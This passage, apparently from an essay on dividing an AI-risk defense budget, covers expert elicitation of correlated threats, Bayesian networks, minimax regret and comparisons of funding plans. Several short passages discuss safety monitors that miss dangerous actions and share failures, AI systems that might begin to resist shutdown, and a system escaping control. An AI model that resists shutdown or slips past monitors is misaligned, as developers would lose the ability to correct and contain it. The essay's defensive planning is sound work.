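Both attacks happen in 30 futures, so the joint chance is 3 percent, three times what it would be if they were independent. The correlation is

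(0.03 − 0.10 × 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.02/0.09 = 0.22.

As in the two-state model of AI progress, a correlation that looks weak corresponds to a large increase in risk. This is another reason to ask experts for the conditional probability and calculate the correlation from it.

### Checking the answers

The table also shows a 7.8 percent chance of the biological attack if there is no cyberattack (70 of 900 futures). An expert who answers 30 percent with a cyberattack, 10 percent without one and 10 percent overall has made a mistake, because the first two answers imply 12 percent overall.

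The joint chance of two events A and B must also stay within these limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Experts are likely to give answers above the upper limit. If the cyberattack has a 10 percent chance, the highest possible answers fall as the biological attack becomes less likely.

| Chance of biological attack | Highest possible chance of it given a cyberattack | Highest possible correlation |
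|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1 |
| 4% | 40% | 0.61 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.30 |

An expert's answers about three events can conflict even if the answers about each pair seem consistent. Suppose cyberattack, biological attack and loss of control each have a 10 percent chance, and an expert thinks a cyberattack would make each of the others 70 percent likely. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 would include a cyberattack, and at least 40 of those would include all three events. Since 100 futures would include a biological attack, the chance of loss of control given a biological attack must be at least 40 percent, and an answer of 30 percent would contradict the expert's other answers.

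Coherent answers can still be wrong. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) describes several common errors, including confusing a conditional probability with its inverse. Doctors often mix up the chance of a positive test given a disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test. If the chance of a cyberattack is 10 percent, the chance of a biological attack is 2 percent and the chance of both is 1 percent, then the biological attack is 10 percent likely given the cyberattack, but the cyberattack is 50 percent likely given the biological attack. Asking experts for counts out of 1,000 futures makes this mistake less likely.

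People also give higher probabilities when they can imagine one event causing another. In one experiment, participants judged whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. Of those who answered, 75 correctly said the two were equally likely, 69 chose the girl and 21 chose the mother. An expert who can easily imagine a cyberattack that cripples hospitals just before an outbreak may similarly overestimate the link between the two. Werner and colleagues recommend asking for alternative scenarios and using experts with different backgrounds.

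A planner also has to avoid treating a correlation in the answers as a cause. The chance of a biological attack falls from 10 to 7.8 percent if no cyberattack happens, but preventing the cyberattack might not lower it at all. If the two are linked only because fast AI progress makes both more likely, a cyberattack is a sign of fast progress and not a cause of the biological attack. The planner therefore needs the experts' reasons for linking the threats as much as their numbers.

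The planner can ask the same kind of question about failures of defenses, such as "Of every 100 dangerous actions that one monitor misses, how many would the other miss too?" The planner should ask experts this only about conditions that a joint test of the two monitors cannot reproduce.

### Combining the experts

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to average them. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates from more experts, or from more ways of asking, improves accuracy, with diminishing returns. The average should be taken over the experts' joint chances, meaning the chance each expert gives to both events happening. Suppose one expert gives the cyberattack a 5 percent chance and answers 15 percent to the conditional question, while another says 15 and 45 percent. Averaging the answers to each question separately gives 10 and 30 percent, which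 imply a joint chance of 3 percent. But the experts' joint chances are 0.75 and 6.75 percent, which average 3.75 percent. The combined answer to the conditional question should then be 37.5 percent (3.75 divided by 10), which is higher than 30 because an attack would be evidence that the second expert had the better view.

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. The questions come from the experts' field, and the organizer knows the answers or soon will. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being above the truth. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once. A statistical test compares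 the actual counts with these to give each expert an accuracy score. Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

The weights can be very uneven. In one of the two groups that Morales-Nápoles and colleagues tested, one person received 93 percent of the weight, another received 7 percent and the other five received none. Poor performance is common, which helps explain such uneven weights. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

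*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies, but the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors performance weights. A fairer check sets the weights on some of the test questions and judges them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* reports that such checks also favor performance weights. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, so a small foundation might reasonably settle for an equal-weight average.

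The test questions should be about dependence. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that people who estimated single quantities well did not necessarily estimate dependence well. In a later rainfall study, described in the 2017 review by Werner and colleagues, weighting experts by their skill at judging dependence produced a better result than any individual expert. For AI threats, an organizer could ask how strongly models' scores on biology and coding tests are correlated, or what share of hospitals hit by ransomware one year were hit again the next. Although neither question is about catastrophe, a poor answer would be a reason to doubt the expert's judgment of how catastrophic threats depend on one another.

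Experts who read the same reports may make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler show that positive dependence among sources can greatly reduce the value of each additional one. As with correlated investments, adding more experts helps only up to a limit. If equally good experts make errors with a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten is only as precise as that of 2.7 independent experts, and adding more can never raise that number above about 3.3. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, found less dependence among real experts than people might have supposed, though they note that more sensitive measures might reveal more. Dependence could be stronger in AI risk than in the fields they studied, because many AI risk specialists rely on the same few evaluations. A planner can ask each expert which sources mattered most, and recruit someone who relies on different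 ones.

### Bayesian networks and fault trees

Few people know enough about both malware and virology to answer the conditional question well. A Bayesian network can avoid this problem. It is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events whose probabilities it affects. Each event has a table that lists its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

The earlier two-state model is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from AI progress to each threat. In that model, if one catastrophe happened, the other had a 29 percent chance of happening too. This is close to the 30 percent answer above, but nobody had to judge it directly. Cyber experts can estimate the cyber risk under fast and slow progress, biologists can do the same for the biological risk, and forecasters can estimate the chance of fast progress. They must all use the same definition of "fast",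 such as a public model passing a named test by a certain date.

With four threats, this network needs nine numbers: one for AI progress and two for each threat. Listing the probability of every combination of the four threats would take 15. The network needs fewer numbers because it assumes that AI progress is the only link between the threats. To check this assumption, the planner can ask an expert to suppose that progress has been fast, and then ask whether news of a cyberattack would still change their estimate of the biological risk. If it would, perhaps because the attack disabled DNA-order screening, the network needs an arrow between those two threats, and someone has to judge that link directly.

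The most detailed application to AI so far covers only cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine kinds of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method in full. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Experts estimate the chance that each step in an attack succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker's AI model can solve tasks of a certain difficulty. This captures some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable AI model makes many steps easier at once.

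In the models, the best AI systems at the time appeared to raise the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A network also takes a lot of work to build. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, with a second round after a discussion. Modeling all four threats this way would take far more work, so a planner might reserve detailed models for the one or two links on which a large sum depends.

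A fault tree is more rigid. It starts with a failure and works backward through the events that could cause it, joined by AND where all must happen and OR where any one is enough. Suppose an intruder has two ways into a network, each with a 50 percent chance of working. If the two are independent, the intruder gets in 75 percent of the time, but only 50 percent of the time if they always work or fail together. Anything on the list of shared dependencies should therefore appear in the tree as one event that feeds several branches. Fault trees suit a defense whose parts an engineer can draw. They suit AI progress less well, because progress changes the chances of many events without determining any of them.

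### Influence matrices

Experts can fill in an influence matrix by marking which risks affect which others, without giving probabilities for every combination. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) built a model from a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 experts. The experts rated the likelihood of 50 global risks and picked the pairs most likely to influence each other, which produced 515 links, about 42 percent of all possible pairs.

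In the model, a risk can start by itself or spread from a linked risk. The researchers used news reports and other sources to establish which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012, then fitted the model to that history. The version with links fit significantly better than the version without them, so the experts' choices contained some information. Cyberattacks were likely to start but unlikely to set off other risks, while severe income disparity was the most likely to do both.

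The ranking of contagious risks adds little, however, because four of the five risks most likely to set off others were also among the five that experts had already rated most likely to occur. The links have no direction, so the model cannot distinguish a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis from a financial crisis that leads to cyberattacks. There is also no history of AI catastrophes to fit the model to. A matrix is most useful as a quick first step to find the few pairs of threats that deserve a full set of conditional questions.

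### Forecasting panels and AI stand-ins

Forecasters normally learn from being wrong, but they rarely can with conditional questions about catastrophes. If no major cyberattack happens by 2030, nobody can check what experts said would follow one. If an attack happens, a single outcome is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. A panel can partly make up for this by adding questions whose conditions will soon be met, such as a new model passing a particular test, and scoring what its members predicted would follow.

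Expert panels have already answered conditional questions about AI capability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reproduced a study in which two groups of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Both groups gave higher estimates for more capable models, but their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A planner who consulted only one group would have missed this disagreement.

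Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether AI models can stand in for the experts. A traditional panel takes three to four months, while a model can be rerun whenever the evidence changes. They gave each model five personas, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst, and had each persona predict how well various AI agents had scored on cybersecurity tests. The two leading models were off by about 5 or 6 points on average. On the malware questions, one model's estimates were closer to those of one human panel than the other human panel's estimates were.

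The models' uncertainty estimates were much less reliable. Their plausible ranges contained the true value 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the test. The personas also added little variety. In the ransomware study, the same model's answers differed by 2.4 points between personas, and by only 0.5 points after the personas had seen a summary of one another's views. Different models with the same persona still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

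AI and human panels disagreed most about numbers without an upper limit, such as how many attackers there would be. Murray and colleagues found that their AI estimators often predicted smaller increases than people did, while one of the models Lorenz and Fritz tested predicted larger ones. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model. Both studies covered quantities within a single threat, so they provide no evidence that AI models can judge how different catastrophes depend on one another. For now, AI stand-ins are probably most useful for finding unclear questions before busy people see them. In one case, most of the AI personas multiplied a ransom by the chance that the victim pays because the briefing listed both figures, and rewording the question fixed the problem.

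Human experts can also anchor on the first number they see. An organizer should collect each expert's answer privately before sharing the others' answers, and keep those first answers after the discussion. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that, for AI panels, the spread of first-round answers indicates uncertainty better than the final spread, which discussion narrows.

### Carrying ranges forward

A single answer of 30 percent doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Suppose the expert thinks the first crisis has a 5 to 15 percent chance, most likely 10, and that if it happens, the second has a 15 to 45 percent chance, most likely 30. The chance of both crises is the product of these two uncertain estimates.

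| Chance of the first crisis | Second is 15% likely | Second is 30% likely | Second is 45% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 2.25% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 2.25% | 4.5% | 6.75% |

The second response team costs $100 million and prevents $4 billion of damage if both crises happen, so it is worth buying when the joint chance is above 2.5 percent. If the two inputs are independent, and each has a 50 percent chance of taking its middle value and a 25 percent chance of taking each end value, there is a 56 percent probability that the joint chance is above 2.5 percent. The average joint chance is 3 percent, which makes the team worth $120 million on average. The planner should therefore buy it, despite a 44 percent probability that the joint chance is too low to justify the cost.

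The inputs may not be independent, since an expert who is too pessimistic about the first crisis may also be too pessimistic about the second. If low values always occur with low values and high with high, the average joint chance rises to about 3.4 percent. With more inputs, a computer can draw thousands of random combinations. Murray and colleagues do this separately for each expert before pooling the results, to preserve the disagreements between experts.

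The ranges can also be used to estimate the value of consulting more experts. In the independent case, knowing the true joint chance before deciding would save about $16 million on average, by avoiding the purchase when it isn't worthwhile. Another panel can only narrow the range, so it is worth less, and it is worth nothing if none of its plausible answers would change the decision.

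## Choosing between spreading and concentrating

Diminishing returns favor spreading a budget, thresholds favor concentrating it, and shared failures favor buying a backup. A planner may find all three in the same budget. The following table shows which choice each finding supports.

| Finding | What it favors | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish steeply | Spreading over threats until the last dollar does equal good everywhere | A small threat may still deserve nothing |
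| A defense has a threshold | Concentrating: fund that defense fully or not at all | A large budget may clear the threshold anyway |
| A common driver raises several threats | Concentrating on the driver, if money can affect it | If people can survive the losses, extra response capacity may be worth more |
| One failure is likely to disable several defenses | An independent backup | Removing the failure can cost more than it saves |
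| Attackers can switch targets | Spreading over targets within a threat, or protecting all of them through one program | Attackers may want only a few of the targets |
| Only the best attempt counts | Concentrating on the best attempt | If nobody knows which is best, several attempts that rest on different assumptions |

When two findings conflict, the planner should usually work out the thresholds first, because they determine which defenses the budget can buy. Suppose a government has $400 million for research into a decisive safety technique, and each of two approaches needs $300 million to produce useful results. Nobody knows which approach is better, which would normally favor trying both, but $200 million for each would achieve nothing. The government should fund one, or find a partner to help fund the other.

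Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor safety techniques that fail in different conditions from the existing ones, even if they fail more often. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If it is paired with an equally accurate monitor that shares half of its failures, about 0.5 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If it is paired instead with a monitor that misses 10 percent but fails independently, only 0.1 percent get past both.

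The planner also has to check that the two defenses can work together. Debate between AI systems, for example, assumes a different training process from the one companies now use. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. A reserve costs less than running two defenses at once, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time to switch.

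### The case for one best bet

None of these rules recommends spreading money for its own sake. Economists, philosophers and funders disagree about whether a funder should ever do so.

In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argues that donors who care about the recipients should give everything to the cause they consider most worthy, especially if their gifts are small relative to the cause. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. A small gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the best cause for the donor's first dollar is also the best for the last. Uncertainty about the causes doesn't change this, because the donor can average over it before choosing.

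The closer the causes are, the smaller a gift has to be to justify giving it all to one of them. In the $600 million example, spending $1 million lowers a 2 percent risk to 1.986 percent. A donor with $1 million should therefore give all of it to that threat, unless another threat's risk is between 1.986 and 2 percent.

*How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* applies similar reasoning to Coefficient Giving. It objects to the funder's grants for criminal justice and land use reform on the grounds that grants for animal advocacy and global catastrophic risks do much more good. This argument holds only while the better causes still have strong projects to fund. In the $600 million example, preventing loss of control is the best use of the first $100 million, but after that biological defense is just as good.

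For a funder who maximizes expected value, diminishing returns are therefore the main reason to spread money over independent threats. The chance of surviving all the threats is the product of the chances of surviving each one, but this adds little reason to spread when every risk is small, as Elga agreed. Spreading money further than diminishing returns justify would require another argument.

### Aversion to risk

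Risk-averse people accept a lower average result to protect against bad ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of rational choice that permits this. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) replies that such caution may be acceptable when people choose for themselves, but that they should maximize expected welfare when choosing for others. Snowden accepts that donors may have other reasons to split their gifts in realistic cases.

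When a catastrophe would end a society, a cautious planner and a bold one both want the highest chance of survival. They can disagree about losses that a society survives, because a cautious planner gives more weight to years when several disasters coincide. This concern is a reason for extra response capacity, but not for equal spending on every threat.

Much of the appeal of spreading may come from a different kind of caution, the wish to avoid having achieved nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities, each with a 50 percent chance of doing no good. Giving to both might reduce the chance of having achieved nothing from 50 to 25 percent. This reassures the donor, but it isn't a reason to think the world will be better off.

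Greaves and colleagues show that such caution can leave everyone worse off. In one case, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but also does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of their projects will succeed. If each donor wants to be sure of making a difference, both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, whereas two risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm.

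The same could happen among funders of AI defense. If each foundation wants at least one visible success, they may all avoid projects that are each likely to fail but would together do more good. A foundation can guard against this by judging its grants as part of what the whole field funds.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and those for AI catastrophes are mostly guesses. The economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret, a rule that doesn't need them. A plan's regret is the gap between its result and the best result that any available plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, credits the rule to Savage, who proposed it in 1951.

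Suppose a planner knows what an established defense would achieve with the whole budget, W, but knows only that a new one would achieve something between L and U. If W lies between those limits and effects are proportional to spending, the rule gives the new defense a share of

(U − W)/(U − L).

If the established defense would remove 2 percentage points of risk and the new one between 1 and 5, the new defense gets (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75 percent, of the budget. The planner's regret is then 0.75 points whether the new defense turns out to be as bad or as good as possible. Regret could reach 1 point if the whole budget went to the new defense, and 3 points if it all went to the established one.

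The rule always divides the money in such cases, but it ignores anything the planner knows about the odds. Suppose the new defense has a 90 percent chance of removing 1 point and a 10 percent chance of removing 5. It then removes 1.4 points on average, compared with 2 for the old defense. The rule would still give the new defense 75 percent of the budget, and the combination would remove 1.55 points on average. A planner who has even rough odds should use them. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) favors the rule for planners who cannot credibly assign probabilities.

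Manski acknowledges two other limits. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) says that the rule always divides the allocation only when there are no large fixed costs, so a threshold can stop it from doing so. Dividing people between two policies also fails when each policy's effects can't be confined to the people under it. Manski's example is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. A government could try two hospital-security programs in different regions, but if it let half of its AI developers follow a weaker safety standard, a system that escaped control could harm people other than those developers' customers.

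One of Manski's examples shows how much the goal matters. A fatal disease infects a whole community, and doctors have two treatments but don't know which one works. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the people saves exactly half. If the two treatments are equally likely to work, the average number of survivors is the same under both plans. But if the community were all of humanity, splitting would cut the chance of extinction from 50 percent to zero. Spreading is valuable here because one surviving group is enough, just as one working layer of defense is enough. It has no such advantage when a society must survive every threat.

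*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a stronger result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. If uncertainty is high and similar for every option, an equal split is close to the best way to protect against the worst case. In the $600 million example, suppose a planner knew that the four risks were 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent but not which threat had which risk. An equal split would leave a total risk of 5.2 percent in every case, while the split that is best under the original figures would leave between 3.9 and 10.4 percent.

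An equal split is reasonable for a planner who cannot rank the threats, but few planners know that little. The uncertainty also differs across the four threats, because cyberattacks have a long record and loss of control has almost none.

### Moral uncertainty

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defends spreading on moral grounds. Some people care most about those alive today, some about future generations, and some about animals as much as humans. Coefficient Giving doubts that any common scale can settle these disagreements, so it divides its money among the views it finds plausible. It also cites diminishing returns as a reason to spread, but accepts that small donors and donors with firm convictions may do better to concentrate.

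A funder who accepts a common scale could instead favor concentrating. An earlier essay, also called *Worldview diversification*, sets out the argument. If one view implies that its favored cause does 10,000 times as much good as the others, even a 1 percent chance that the view is right makes that cause 100 times better on average. Whether moral uncertainty favors spreading therefore depends on whether the funder thinks the views can be compared.

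In either case, the argument supports dividing money among broad causes more than among the four AI threats. Coefficient Giving treats preventing global catastrophes as a single worldview, which would include the catastrophic forms of all four threats. People who disagree about how much animals matter, for example, can still agree on how bad a pandemic would be.

Values matter more when the threats do different kinds of harm. Someone who cares mainly about future generations will give extra weight to loss of control, because it could be irreversible. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when no catastrophe follows will give extra weight to information defense. A planner can calculate the best split under each view and identify the spending they have in common. Where the splits differ, a compromise between them is easier to defend than four equal shares, which may match neither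 view.

### Learning

Funding several approaches can show which ones work. Manski calls this adaptive diversification and illustrates it with a school district that has a new program to prepare students for high school. Under the old curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. The district initially knows only that the average under the new program will be between 0 and 4. Using the minimax-regret rule, the district first puts 32.5 percent of students in the program, then raises the share to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent as good results arrive over four years.

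A planner can get much of this benefit without an even split. Suppose each of two techniques is equally likely to remove 0, 1 or 2 points of risk per $100 million spent. The planner has $100 million this year and $100 million next year, and can see this year's results before spending the rest.

| Approach | Average risk removed over two years |
|---|---|
| Pick one technique and never reconsider | 2.00 points |
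| Try one technique and switch if it fails | 2.33 points |
| Split the first year's money, then fund the better technique | 2.44 points |

Three quarters of the gain comes from measuring results and being willing to switch. The argument also requires observable results, which a defense against catastrophe rarely provides, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether or not the defense works. Planners therefore have to measure something they can observe more often, such as the share of planted flaws that a monitor catches.

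Coefficient Giving adds that working in several areas lets it move money quickly when its views change. Keeping that option open can add very little risk. The best split of the $600 million gives nothing to information defense, so nobody in the government would be learning about that threat. Taking $10 million from each of the other three defenses to run a small information program would raise total risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. The increase is so small because all four remaining risks are equal. The program would still have to be large enough to employ people who know the subject.

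### Four plans for $600 million

A planner can compare complete plans under specific mistakes, which is easier than deciding whether to favor diversification in general. The four plans below are for the same $600 million, with amounts in the order loss of control, biological, cyber, information:

- Plan A is the best split under the original figures: $300 million, $200 million, $100 million and nothing.
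- Plan B gives each threat $150 million.
- Plan C puts everything into loss of control.
- Plan D spends $100 million on removing a shared failure and divides the other $500 million in the best way under the original figures.

In the first of three cases, the original figures are correct and no shared failure is possible. In the second, there is a 20 percent chance of an event that disables every defense. In the third, the planner has mistakenly swapped two risks: the risk from cyberattack is actually 8 percent and the risk from loss of control is 2 percent. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe and, in parentheses, the regret in percentage points.

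| Plan | Original figures hold | 20% chance of shared failure | Two risks swapped | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9% (0) | 6.0% (1.3) | 6.1% (0.9) | 1.3 |
| B | 5.2% (1.3) | 7.0% (2.3) | 5.2% (0) | 2.3 |
| C | 7.0% (3.1) | 8.4% (3.7) | 12.6% (7.4) | 7.4 |
| D | 4.7% (0.8) | 4.7% (0) | 7.5% (2.3) | 2.3 |

Plan A is the best of the four in only one case, but its worst regret is the smallest, at 1.3 points. Plan D is best if the shared failure is a real danger, and Plan B is best if the planner has swapped the two risks, but each does considerably worse than Plan A in some other case. Plan C is never the best, and it leaves more than twice as much risk as Plan B if the planner has backed the wrong threat.

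Spreading the money protects against the swapped risks but not against the shared failure, which still adds 1.8 points to total risk under Plan B. Only Plan D, which pays to remove the shared failure, avoids that increase.

A plan's regret depends on which other plans are considered. Suppose the planner adds Plan E, which gives $200 million each to loss of control, biological and cyber defense. Its total risk is 4.4, 6.4 and 4.4 percent in the three cases, lower than Plan B's in each. Adding Plan E raises Plan A's worst regret to 1.7 points, the same as Plan E's. The two plans now tie under minimax regret, so the planner has to judge how likely the mistake is. If the shared failure is not a concern, Plan E has the lower average risk when the chance of a swap is above about 22 percent.

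The list of plans can also omit a good one. In the earlier example where biological defense has no effect below $300 million, Plan A leaves a total risk of 6.9 percent. None of the other four plans does better, so Plan A's regret is zero, even though fully funding biological defense could lower the risk to 4.3 percent. The planner should therefore write down the cases first, then include at least one plan designed for each.

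### Judging someone else's allocation

Someone reviewing a budget can ask how total risk would change if $50 million moved from one threat to another. A planner who cannot answer has probably not compared the threats. Under Plan B, moving that amount from information to loss of control would lower total risk by about 0.7 points, so the equal split is clearly wasteful if the original figures are right. Under Plan A, the opposite move would raise total risk by about 0.1 points.

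Signs of a sound allocation:

- The planner can say roughly what the last million dollars achieves against each threat.
- Any threat that gets nothing has a stated reason, such as a small risk or enough money from other funders.
- Every funded defense has enough money to work.
- Backups use a different model, supplier or assumption from the defenses they support, and someone has tested them together.
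- The planner has compared complete plans, as Elga and colleagues recommend, and can name evidence that would change the choice.

Signs of an even split adopted to avoid choosing:

- The estimated risks differ widely but the amounts do not, and nobody argues that the estimates are worthless.
- The split depends on how the committee names the threats. If it listed attacks on companies and attacks on infrastructure separately, five equal shares would raise cyber defense from 25 to 40 percent of the budget.
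- Some defenses get less than they need to work, so that no program goes without.
- The planner calls the budget balanced or resilient but can't name a failure that the spreading would protect against.
- The shares stay the same after new evidence changes the estimates of risk.
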